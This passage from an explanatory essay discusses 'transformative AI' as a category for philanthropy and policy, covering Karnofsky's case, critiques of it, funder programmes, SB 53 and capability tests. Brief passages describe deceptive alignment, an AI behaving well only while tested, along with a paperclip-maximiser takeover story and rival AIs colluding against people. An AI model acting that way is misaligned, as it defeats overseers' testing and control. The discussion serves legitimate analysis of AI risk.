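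A funder could accept nearly all of this and still follow Karnofsky's argument, since better DNA screening is a good example of early work that reduces a catastrophic risk. But resilience is useful only against disasters that leave somebody able to recover. It also conflicts with some other precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing models openly because it spreads power and helps defenders, but acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The AI Futures Project adds that if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI both have goals that conflict with people's, the two might make a deal.

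### Made-up probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations like the one above. They think a probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Nobody has either for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It may even be unclear whether a given policy would increase or reduce the danger. So they think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates, which reasonable people can reject.

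This last point is much weaker against a foundation than against a government. Paying willing researchers to study AI safety takes away nobody's freedom. The foundation also can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate, because it has to spend its money on something. If it ignores AI, it in effect assumes that work on AI has a smaller expected benefit than its other grants.

The AI Futures Project objects that estimates for more familiar dangers are hardly better. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about, although the virus was already spreading fast in Wuhan. Their mistake shows that a lack of solid probabilities is a poor reason to assume things will be fine,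 though one correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are right.

*Pascal's mugging* is a more extreme case. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an unimaginably large reward. He is almost certainly lying, but if you decide by multiplying probabilities by benefits, he can always promise enough to make you hand over the wallet. Karnofsky had earlier compared some arguments for working on AI risk to Pascal's mugging, so he had to explain why his own argument was different.

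He answered that "I can't prove that the probability is very low" is not a good reason to call it reasonably high. His 10% came from an investigation that could have produced a lower number, and he thought 10% was large enough for him to distinguish from other probabilities.

This is a good answer for T. But the chance that the programme in the example prevents a catastrophe is T × C × R, or 1 in 20,000, and a donor who pays for a hundredth of the programme has a 1 in 2 million chance of preventing one. Karnofsky's investigation of timing supports only the estimate of T. These odds are still very different from the mugger's, since no one could say whether his chance of telling the truth was one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion. However, a funder who can't tell whether R is 1% or 0.001% has a milder version of the same problem.

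### Doubts about the accident

Ben Garfinkel (2018) examined the argument that AI could cause catastrophic accidents. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, he found that most of the published case came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. In the usual story, one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else in the world. Somebody then gives it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to achieve it.

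Garfinkel doubted that a single system would make such a jump. The story also reverses the usual order of machine learning, in which developers first choose the feedback and the system then gradually becomes capable. Human preferences may not be too subtle for a machine to learn, since machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can describe precisely either. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he added that if AI improved gradually, people would probably see smaller failures before any disastrous ones.

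Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that if an organisation told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, the organisation would switch it off long before putting it in charge of anything important.

But good behaviour in a minor role may not carry over to a powerful one. An AI could behave well in tests only because it was being tested, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that better AI can help to detect. Karnofsky's example of the altered sensor doesn't require deception, since the program might behave well only because it hadn't yet found the better strategy. Small early failures are useful warnings, but their absence is weaker evidence of safety when the next system is much more capable than the last.

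Garfinkel still favoured work on AI. He said in 2018 that AI safety and governance were "head and shoulders above most areas" because they offered at least plausible ways to improve the distant future. These doubts also do not affect the risk of misuse, which would be enough by itself to support the third premise.

### Could anyone have improved the industrial revolution?

The fourth premise is that early work can help, and here the comparison with history may weaken Karnofsky's case. Garfinkel accepts the comparison as a measure of size. In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), he says the Neolithic and industrial revolutions would be the closest analogues if AI replaced human labour in most domains. But he objects that a very important event may offer no *leverage*, meaning a chance to change the distant future for the better in a foreseeable way.

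Garfinkel imagines an Englishman in 1780 who knows that industrialisation will change everything and wants it to go well for people today. It isn't clear what he could have done. When pressed in a 2020 interview, Garfinkel suggested that such a person might have helped new technology to spread faster or tried to influence which country industrialised first. But Britain's dominance had largely faded 200 years later, so even success might not have lasted. Somebody in 10,000 BC who foresaw the importance of farming would have faced an even harder problem.

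Garfinkel's objection is strong, but it applies only to lasting effects. The same Englishman could have done a great deal for people in his own century, for example by campaigning to keep young children out of textile mills decades before Parliament acted. The first expected-value calculation counts only people alive when the catastrophe happens, so the objection hardly affects it. The objection matters mainly for funders whose case depends on future generations.

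One reply is that AI might cause extinction, which the early factories could not. Extinction is permanent, and almost everybody can foresee that it would be bad. If the industrial revolution had carried a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone, somebody who reduced that chance in 1780 would have greatly influenced the present.

The other reply is *lock-in*, but Garfinkel thought historical examples of it were rare. Major religions have lasted for thousands of years and the American constitution for more than two centuries, but ancient Egypt was powerful for thousands of years and has little influence today. It is also hard to know what is worth preserving, since a rule that works well now might be terrible in a very different world. He doubted that anyone would soon make truly irreversible decisions about AI.

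Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI could remove the main reasons past institutions changed. Rulers die, their successors have other ideas, subordinates rebel, and foreign powers invade. An institution run by AGI could store an exact record of its founders' values, make many copies, and correct any errors by comparing them. In situations the founders hadn't foreseen, it could consult a stored AI system that understood what they wanted. Its workers and soldiers could also be AI systems with the same goals. They thought such an institution could probably pursue those goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if no rival was strong enough to overthrow it.

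This argument is about what AGI would make possible, not what people would choose to do with it. The institution would need overwhelming power, or powerful actors would have to agree to set it up. But the possibility is a fairly good answer to Garfinkel's historical point, because ancient Egypt had no way to copy its rulers. Garfinkel accepted in the 2020 interview that values written into software might be more stable than traditional institutions.

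Both replies depend on particular features of AI rather than on the size of the transition. AI that made energy almost free might transform the world as much as steam did but give a philanthropist no more lasting leverage than the Englishman had. Under the threshold, this AI would fall in the same category as AGI that makes a government permanent.

### Acting now or later

Even if AI offers leverage at some point, it might not do so now. MacAskill raised a general form of this doubt in 2019, when he asked whether the present is the most influential time in history. He defined a time's influence as how much good a donor can do by spending money directly then, compared with donors at other times. If the present isn't especially influential, it may be better to invest the money and let wiser people spend it later.

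MacAskill began with a low prior probability that our century is the most influential. If civilisation lasts for *n* centuries and we know nothing else about them, that probability is 1/*n*, or one in a million for a million centuries. To raise it to even 10%, we would need evidence more than 100,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. He doubted that arguments about AI were so reliable. He also noted that people's knowledge of how to help the future has improved over time, which suggests that later generations will do better than we can.

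The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the prior shouldn't treat all centuries alike. Extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, and after either one, no later century can be influential. Decisive events therefore tend to come early, so a reasonable prior should favour early centuries.

A funder also doesn't need to show that this is the most influential century of all, only that spending on AI now does more good than the alternatives, including saving. MacAskill's argument counts strongly against confidence that our time is unique. It counts much less against spending some money on a risk that might materialise within 20 years, because money invested for later donors can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

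However, work can come too early to be useful. Garfinkel gives the example of an ancient Greek who noticed that some eels were electric but could have done nothing useful about electrification. Karnofsky once thought safety research was in a similar position, because future AI would work so differently from existing AI. He changed his mind partly because this worry is weakest if transformative AI arrives within 20 years. If it arrives in a century, the early work may be wasted, but there will be time to do it again.

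A few precedents are encouraging. In the 1970s, for example, scientists met to agree on rules for genetic engineering before it had much effect on the world. Howie Lempel, who interviewed Garfinkel, thought that some of the resulting norms had survived, but that others had become outdated and that the norms did not cover some dangerous experiments.

The fifth premise has held up less well. Karnofsky worried as early as 2016 that well-funded laboratories might do all the useful work themselves. Garfinkel estimated in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. The field has grown a lot since then, so an extra million dollars probably buys a smaller reduction in risk than it did, unless the early work has made later work more productive. But catastrophic misalignment is still neglected relative to subjects such as bias and fairness,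 which had at least ten times as many papers at major AI conferences in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project.

### Harms below the threshold

A high threshold may make smaller changes look unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor list many harms AI could cause without a catastrophe, such as heavy job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, lasting discrimination and the decline of the free press. They think these harms matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. Early industry caused similar harms, including brutal working conditions and great inequality, although it made people much richer in the long run.

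Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was also interested in surveillance, self-driving cars and automation that fell short of the threshold, but he thought most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI.

Ranking risks by expected harm does not require a threshold for the size of the change. Suppose one development has a 10% chance of doing as much harm as a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution could do, and another has a 90% chance of doing a fifth as much. Counting the harm from such a transition as 1, the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the first development and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the second. The second is therefore more important, but someone who considered only changes as large as the industrial revolution would overlook it.

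Karnofsky ranked job loss below misuse and accidents for three reasons. He expected it to develop gradually, with chances to respond. He thought it was less extreme and less likely to become a global catastrophe. He also thought it was somewhat less neglected. He added that all this could easily change.

Ten years later, the evidence about speed mostly supports him. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the journalist Derek Thompson that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and jobs and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But this shows only how AI has affected work so far. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could outperform experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, firms that do most of their work on computers might replace people much faster than governments could adapt.

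The weakest of his three claims now seems to be that job loss is less extreme. In Trammell and Korinek's model, workers' share of income falls towards zero if machines can do everything people do. Garfinkel suggested that people whose labour had little value might lose political representation as well as income. A government that no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers, officials or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them. If AI systems also policed the country, citizens might never regain their influence. Job loss could then lead to the permanent dictatorship that Karnofsky feared from misuse, even if nobody had planned it.

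His point about neglectedness probably still holds, since unions, employers and politicians all have reasons to worry about jobs. But most of them are thinking about unemployment over the next few years. Far fewer people are likely to be working on how to protect democracy if most citizens' labour became worthless, and a funder that treats job loss as a single problem could easily miss this part.

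### Ranking by existential risk

Funders can also rank causes directly by *existential risk*, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. The main reason for singling out such risks comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, a podcast episode about the philosopher David Thorstad's work, quotes him at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. With today's population, the first war would kill nearly 8 billion people. The second would kill about 80 million more, but it would also prevent every future generation from existing.

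The two ways of ranking agree about some possible developments and disagree sharply about others:

| Possible development | Ranked by size of transformation | Ranked by existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes nearly everybody rich and healthy, with little danger | Very high | Low |
| AI helps to make a world dictatorship permanent | Very high | Very high |
| An AI disaster kills a billion people, but civilisation recovers | High | Low or uncertain |
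| An AI useful only for designing pathogens gives terrorists a small chance of killing everyone | Easy to overlook, because the AI would otherwise change little | High |
| A fifth of workers lose their jobs for ten years | Low | Low |

Ranking technologies by how much they would transform the world can put a safe one ahead of a dangerous one, because it combines benefits and harms in one measure of size. A funder still has to ask how likely the bad outcomes are and whether anyone can prevent them. The ranking can also miss a small chance of extinction from a system that will most likely never have much effect. But it can draw attention to a development before anybody knows exactly how it might go wrong, which was roughly the situation with AI in 2016.

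Existential risk is a more direct measure of danger, but it doesn't count a billion deaths if humanity eventually recovers. Garfinkel admitted that this way of thinking is "somewhat callous", since it can make even a medium-sized war seem unimportant. It also depends on how much weight future people deserve. Someone who gives them none will see much less difference between Parfit's two wars. Because the possible loss is so vast, the ranking can depend almost entirely on tiny differences in probability that nobody can measure, which brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

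In practice Karnofsky used a criterion between the two. He wanted to focus on risks that might become global catastrophes, which include a disaster that kills a billion people even if civilisation survives it. This criterion excludes the safe technology in the first row of the table and includes the disaster in the third. It would also include the AI that designs pathogens, but he limited the focus to misuse and accidents "involving transformative AI", so whether that system qualified could depend on whether people expected the terrorists to succeed.

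## How funders and researchers have used the category

Open Philanthropy turned Karnofsky's focus on risks "involving transformative AI" into a rule for choosing grants. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (Muehlhauser, 2020) describes how staff applied it to *AI governance*, the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. They funded a project if they thought it had a decent chance of making transformative AI turn out well. The people doing the work didn't have to care about transformative AI, and much of the work addressed more immediate problems.

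For example, Open Philanthropy supported the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which gathers data on AI investment and semiconductors. A government might use such data to set trade policy next year, but it would also need it to control who could build a world-changing system. The rule therefore depended on a grant's likely consequences rather than its subject, which left staff wide discretion.

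Coefficient Giving applied the same rule to outside applicants in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026. It invited projects in six areas, including law, international governance and the policies of AI companies, but excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. The funder also described this as wanting proposals that addressed impacts "on the scale of 'transformative AI'". Research on who is liable when an AI helps somebody make a biological weapon could qualify, but research on biased hiring software normally would not.

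The two versions of the rule select slightly different projects. A plan for sharing the gains from a safe AI boom would address large enough impacts but wouldn't reduce any catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving assessed how each project would reduce catastrophic risks, so it probably selected projects mainly on that basis. The reference to transformative AI mainly indicated to applicants how large the risk had to be.

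### A common subject for economists

Researchers who disagree about AGI can still study what a very large change would do to the economy. Anton Korinek observes that both AI experts and critics who consider recent progress overhyped acknowledge deep uncertainty. He thinks the possible consequences are so important that economists have to analyse them despite this uncertainty.

Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates of AI's effect on productivity are among the lowest, has also studied transformative technology. According to Ruan, Acemoglu and Lensman showed in 2024 that society might do best to adopt such a technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and its adopters don't bear all of them. In the same year, Charles Jones analysed the trade-off between faster growth from AI and existential risk. Economists can work on either problem whether they put the chance of explosive growth at 1% or 50%.

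Open Philanthropy, which coined the term, paid for some of the early discussion of transformative AI. Its *Stanford University AI Economic Impacts Workshop* records a gift of $120,000 for a workshop on the technology's effects, which Erik Brynjolfsson's laboratory helped to organise. Other funders have since contributed. The National Bureau of Economic Research's page *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025) lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft as supporters of the Stanford conference that September. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have also edited a volume of sixteen studies, on subjects from market structure to human purpose.

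Economists define transformative AI differently, so some of their apparent disagreements may not be real. A study of software that can do mental but not physical work might predict higher wages for bricklayers, while a study of machines that can do all work might predict lower ones.

### Planning for a world that AI has changed

In 2026 the category began to affect causes that have little to do with AI safety. Coefficient Giving took applications until 21 August for its *Request for Proposals* on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI", and expected to allocate $10–30 million. Deena Mousa, a programme officer there, said that global health philanthropy had usually assumed relative continuity with the past. In the call, Coefficient Giving asked what donors should do differently if that assumption is wrong.

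An example with invented numbers shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose a donor can fund only one of two projects. The first would develop a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, and would do so ten years sooner than anybody else, saving 10,000 lives. The second would improve clinical trials and drug regulation in poor countries, so that each new treatment reaches patients three years sooner. If only one comparable treatment is being developed, the second project saves 3,000 lives, and the donor should choose the first.

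Now suppose AI greatly speeds up medical research. Somebody else would have developed the first treatment only two years later, so the first project saves just 2,000 lives. But ten comparable treatments are now on the way instead of one, and the second project saves 30,000. If *p* is the probability of this future, the expected numbers of lives saved are:

first project: 10,000 − 8,000*p*

second project: 3,000 + 27,000*p*

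The two are equal when *p* is 20%, so the donor can think AI will probably not transform medicine and still have good reason to switch.

Coefficient Giving's suggestions follow similar reasoning. AI might speed up drug design far more than trials, regulatory review or manufacturing, and trial sites take years to prepare. If AI takes over work in call centres and software outsourcing, some poor countries could lose a route out of poverty and much of the tax revenue that pays for their clinics. The call therefore also invites research on tax systems that depend less on wages. It doesn't cover ordinary projects that use AI as a tool, such as an app that helps nurses diagnose malaria, although the funder supports some of those elsewhere.

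So far the assumption has redirected little money. The $10–30 million is 1–3% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has announced for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. The funder says it has no firm view of what the strongest proposals will look like, so it is still mostly looking for ideas.

### New names and more money

On 15 October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had mistaken the organisation for an opponent of AI, or of technology in general, and that staff also wanted room to fund work on AI's largest benefits. The vast majority of grants still went towards preventing catastrophes, and staff did not change how they chose grants.

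In 2026, EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and launched the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its managers wanted to spend their time on other work, and some of their favourite grants had been legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. EA Funds chose a new name so that a new team could build its own reputation. Giving What We Can, which evaluates charitable funds, decided in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not rely on its assessment of the old fund to judge the new one.

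The fund's scope changed along with its name. The old fund could support anything that might improve the long-term future, although most of its recent grants were for AI. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new one does not currently support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless that work also involves AI. It does welcome some projects unrelated to catastrophe, such as research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Its grants are typically $10,000–150,000, and it started with about $1 million.

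Coefficient Giving operates on a much larger scale. One compiler of information about AI safety funders estimates that it gave the field $400 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026, but warns that such figures are often best guesses. The 2025 figure counts only public grants, and the compiler doesn't know how much Coefficient Giving gave privately. If the 2026 figure includes private grants, the true increase is smaller than it looks.

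The compiler's figures for all funders add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving's share falls from roughly 70% to 55%, so the field still depends heavily on one organisation's judgment.

### Is the field still neglected?

AI safety and security receives more than a billion dollars a year, so it is clearly less neglected than it was when GiveWell surveyed it in 2015. Coefficient Giving still considers it underfunded. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) compares the field with climate change, to which philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion in 2023. Staff estimated that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450–750 million. If giving to AI safety and security reaches $1.8 billion in 2026, climate philanthropy at its 2023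 level would be only five to eight times as large.

Berger and Oehlsen report in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that capital spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024. That was roughly 270 to 440 times what philanthropists gave to safety. They also cite a forecast that such spending will reach $1 trillion by 2027. Safety philanthropy would then have to reach $2.25–3.75 billion to keep the same ratio. Giving has recently grown fast enough that it might.

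These ratios are a rough guide to neglectedness, because much of the money for data centres pays for services that people already use, and philanthropic totals leave out what companies and governments spend on safety. How much the next grant matters depends on what useful work remains, and a field can need far less money than the industry it studies.

Coefficient Giving's staff say they can usually point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. These opportunities exist partly because some grantees want most of their income to come from other sources, and some political groups are a poor fit for Good Ventures. The estimate may be somewhat generous, since the staff were trying to attract donors when they made it.

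However, the field may now lack founders more than money. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Examples include policy advice in important countries that others have overlooked. Both claims about neglectedness can be true, since a problem can have plenty of willing donors but nobody working on it. In that case, a capable founder is worth much more than another million dollars, and a funder that measures neglectedness by spending alone will misjudge it.

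### A threshold or a label?

Funders don't use the term consistently enough for a reader to assume that it refers to the 2016 threshold:

| Fund or call | What it mainly supports | Does it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI governance call, closed in January 2026 | Reducing catastrophic risks | Yes, by referring applicants to a definition |
| Open Philanthropy's capacity-building call | Training, events and public discussion | Yes, changes at least as large as those of the two revolutions |
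| Navigating Transformative AI, as announced in 2025 | Mostly reducing catastrophic risks | No |
| Coefficient Giving's global health call, 2026 | Preparing for large but non-catastrophic changes | No |
| EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, 2026 | Early-stage projects, mostly on catastrophic risks | No |

The second row refers to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which closely follows Karnofsky's wording. Its examples of suitable projects include a conference for economists and a workshop on governing explosive growth.

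The global health call uses the term more loosely. One of the possible futures it describes, explosive growth, could easily meet the 2016 definition. Another, the loss of outsourced office jobs, could be terrible for India or the Philippines but wouldn't by itself change civilisation as much as farming did. EA Funds treats being transformative as a matter of degree when it advises people who doubt that AI will be "a particularly transformative technology" to donate elsewhere.

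Loose wording does little harm in the global health call, because preparing for smaller changes is also useful. It matters more when people compare funders or add up their spending, because the totals may mix very different kinds of work.

### Why laws and laboratories use other thresholds

Even when a funder applies the 2016 threshold strictly, nobody can check the decision at the time. A malaria charity can count cases a year after handing out nets, but a grant meant to improve a future transition may not show results until the transition happens, if it ever does. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that this leaves the field with little useful feedback on which strategies work.

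Funders can partly make up for this by testing smaller claims. Berger and Oehlsen describe two studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons, both from groups Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other found that the models of the time didn't substantially increase the risk of an attack. The studies looked at somewhat different conditions, but researchers can at least repeat and improve them without waiting for a catastrophe.

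A funder cannot tell from the size of a transition which policies would improve it. Muehlhauser wondered in 2020 whether stricter regulation in America and Europe would make AI safer or just move its development to countries with lower standards. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If it also has a 30% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units, or $100,000 per unit.

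Regulators would struggle to use the category because they need to know which systems to inspect. Muehlhauser called it "an open empirical question" which kinds of AI could have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. In his view, even narrow software in a nuclear command system might qualify. Under a law that covered "transformative AI", inspectors would have to guess whether to examine a leading AI company's systems or military software of this kind.

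California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses computing power instead. It defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including those used to modify the model later. A developer can estimate this before training begins, using a common approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The law requires large developers of such models to publish their safety plans. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Muehlhauser guessed that a disaster large enough to derail progress would cause about 1 billion casualties, 20 million times the law's figure.

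Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the systems that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

Laboratories can test for dangerous abilities directly. Under the rules OpenAI used in 2025, a model reached the "High" level of biological and chemical risk if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. The company had to add safeguards before releasing such a model. Coefficient Giving reports that GPT-5 reached that level. GPT-5 was far from transformative in Karnofsky's sense, but OpenAI could tell that it should take precautions without judging whether the model was transformative.

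Researchers can also use such tests to link an ability to an estimate of risk. In a survey cited by Coefficient Giving, experts and superforecasters estimated that AI able to match top virologists on certain laboratory problems would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely in any year by 2028. Leading models reached some of those abilities within months.

Ability tests can't begin until there is a model to test, and Berger and Oehlsen note that companies can't fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have built it. The tests also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Before a model is built, a computing threshold can identify it as one that will need testing, so the two work better together than either alone. Coefficient Giving still uses transformative AI to decide what its AI programme is for, but it has also paid for ability tests. Evaluators now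 use two of them, Cybench for cyberattacks and LAB-Bench for biology, to examine leading models before release.
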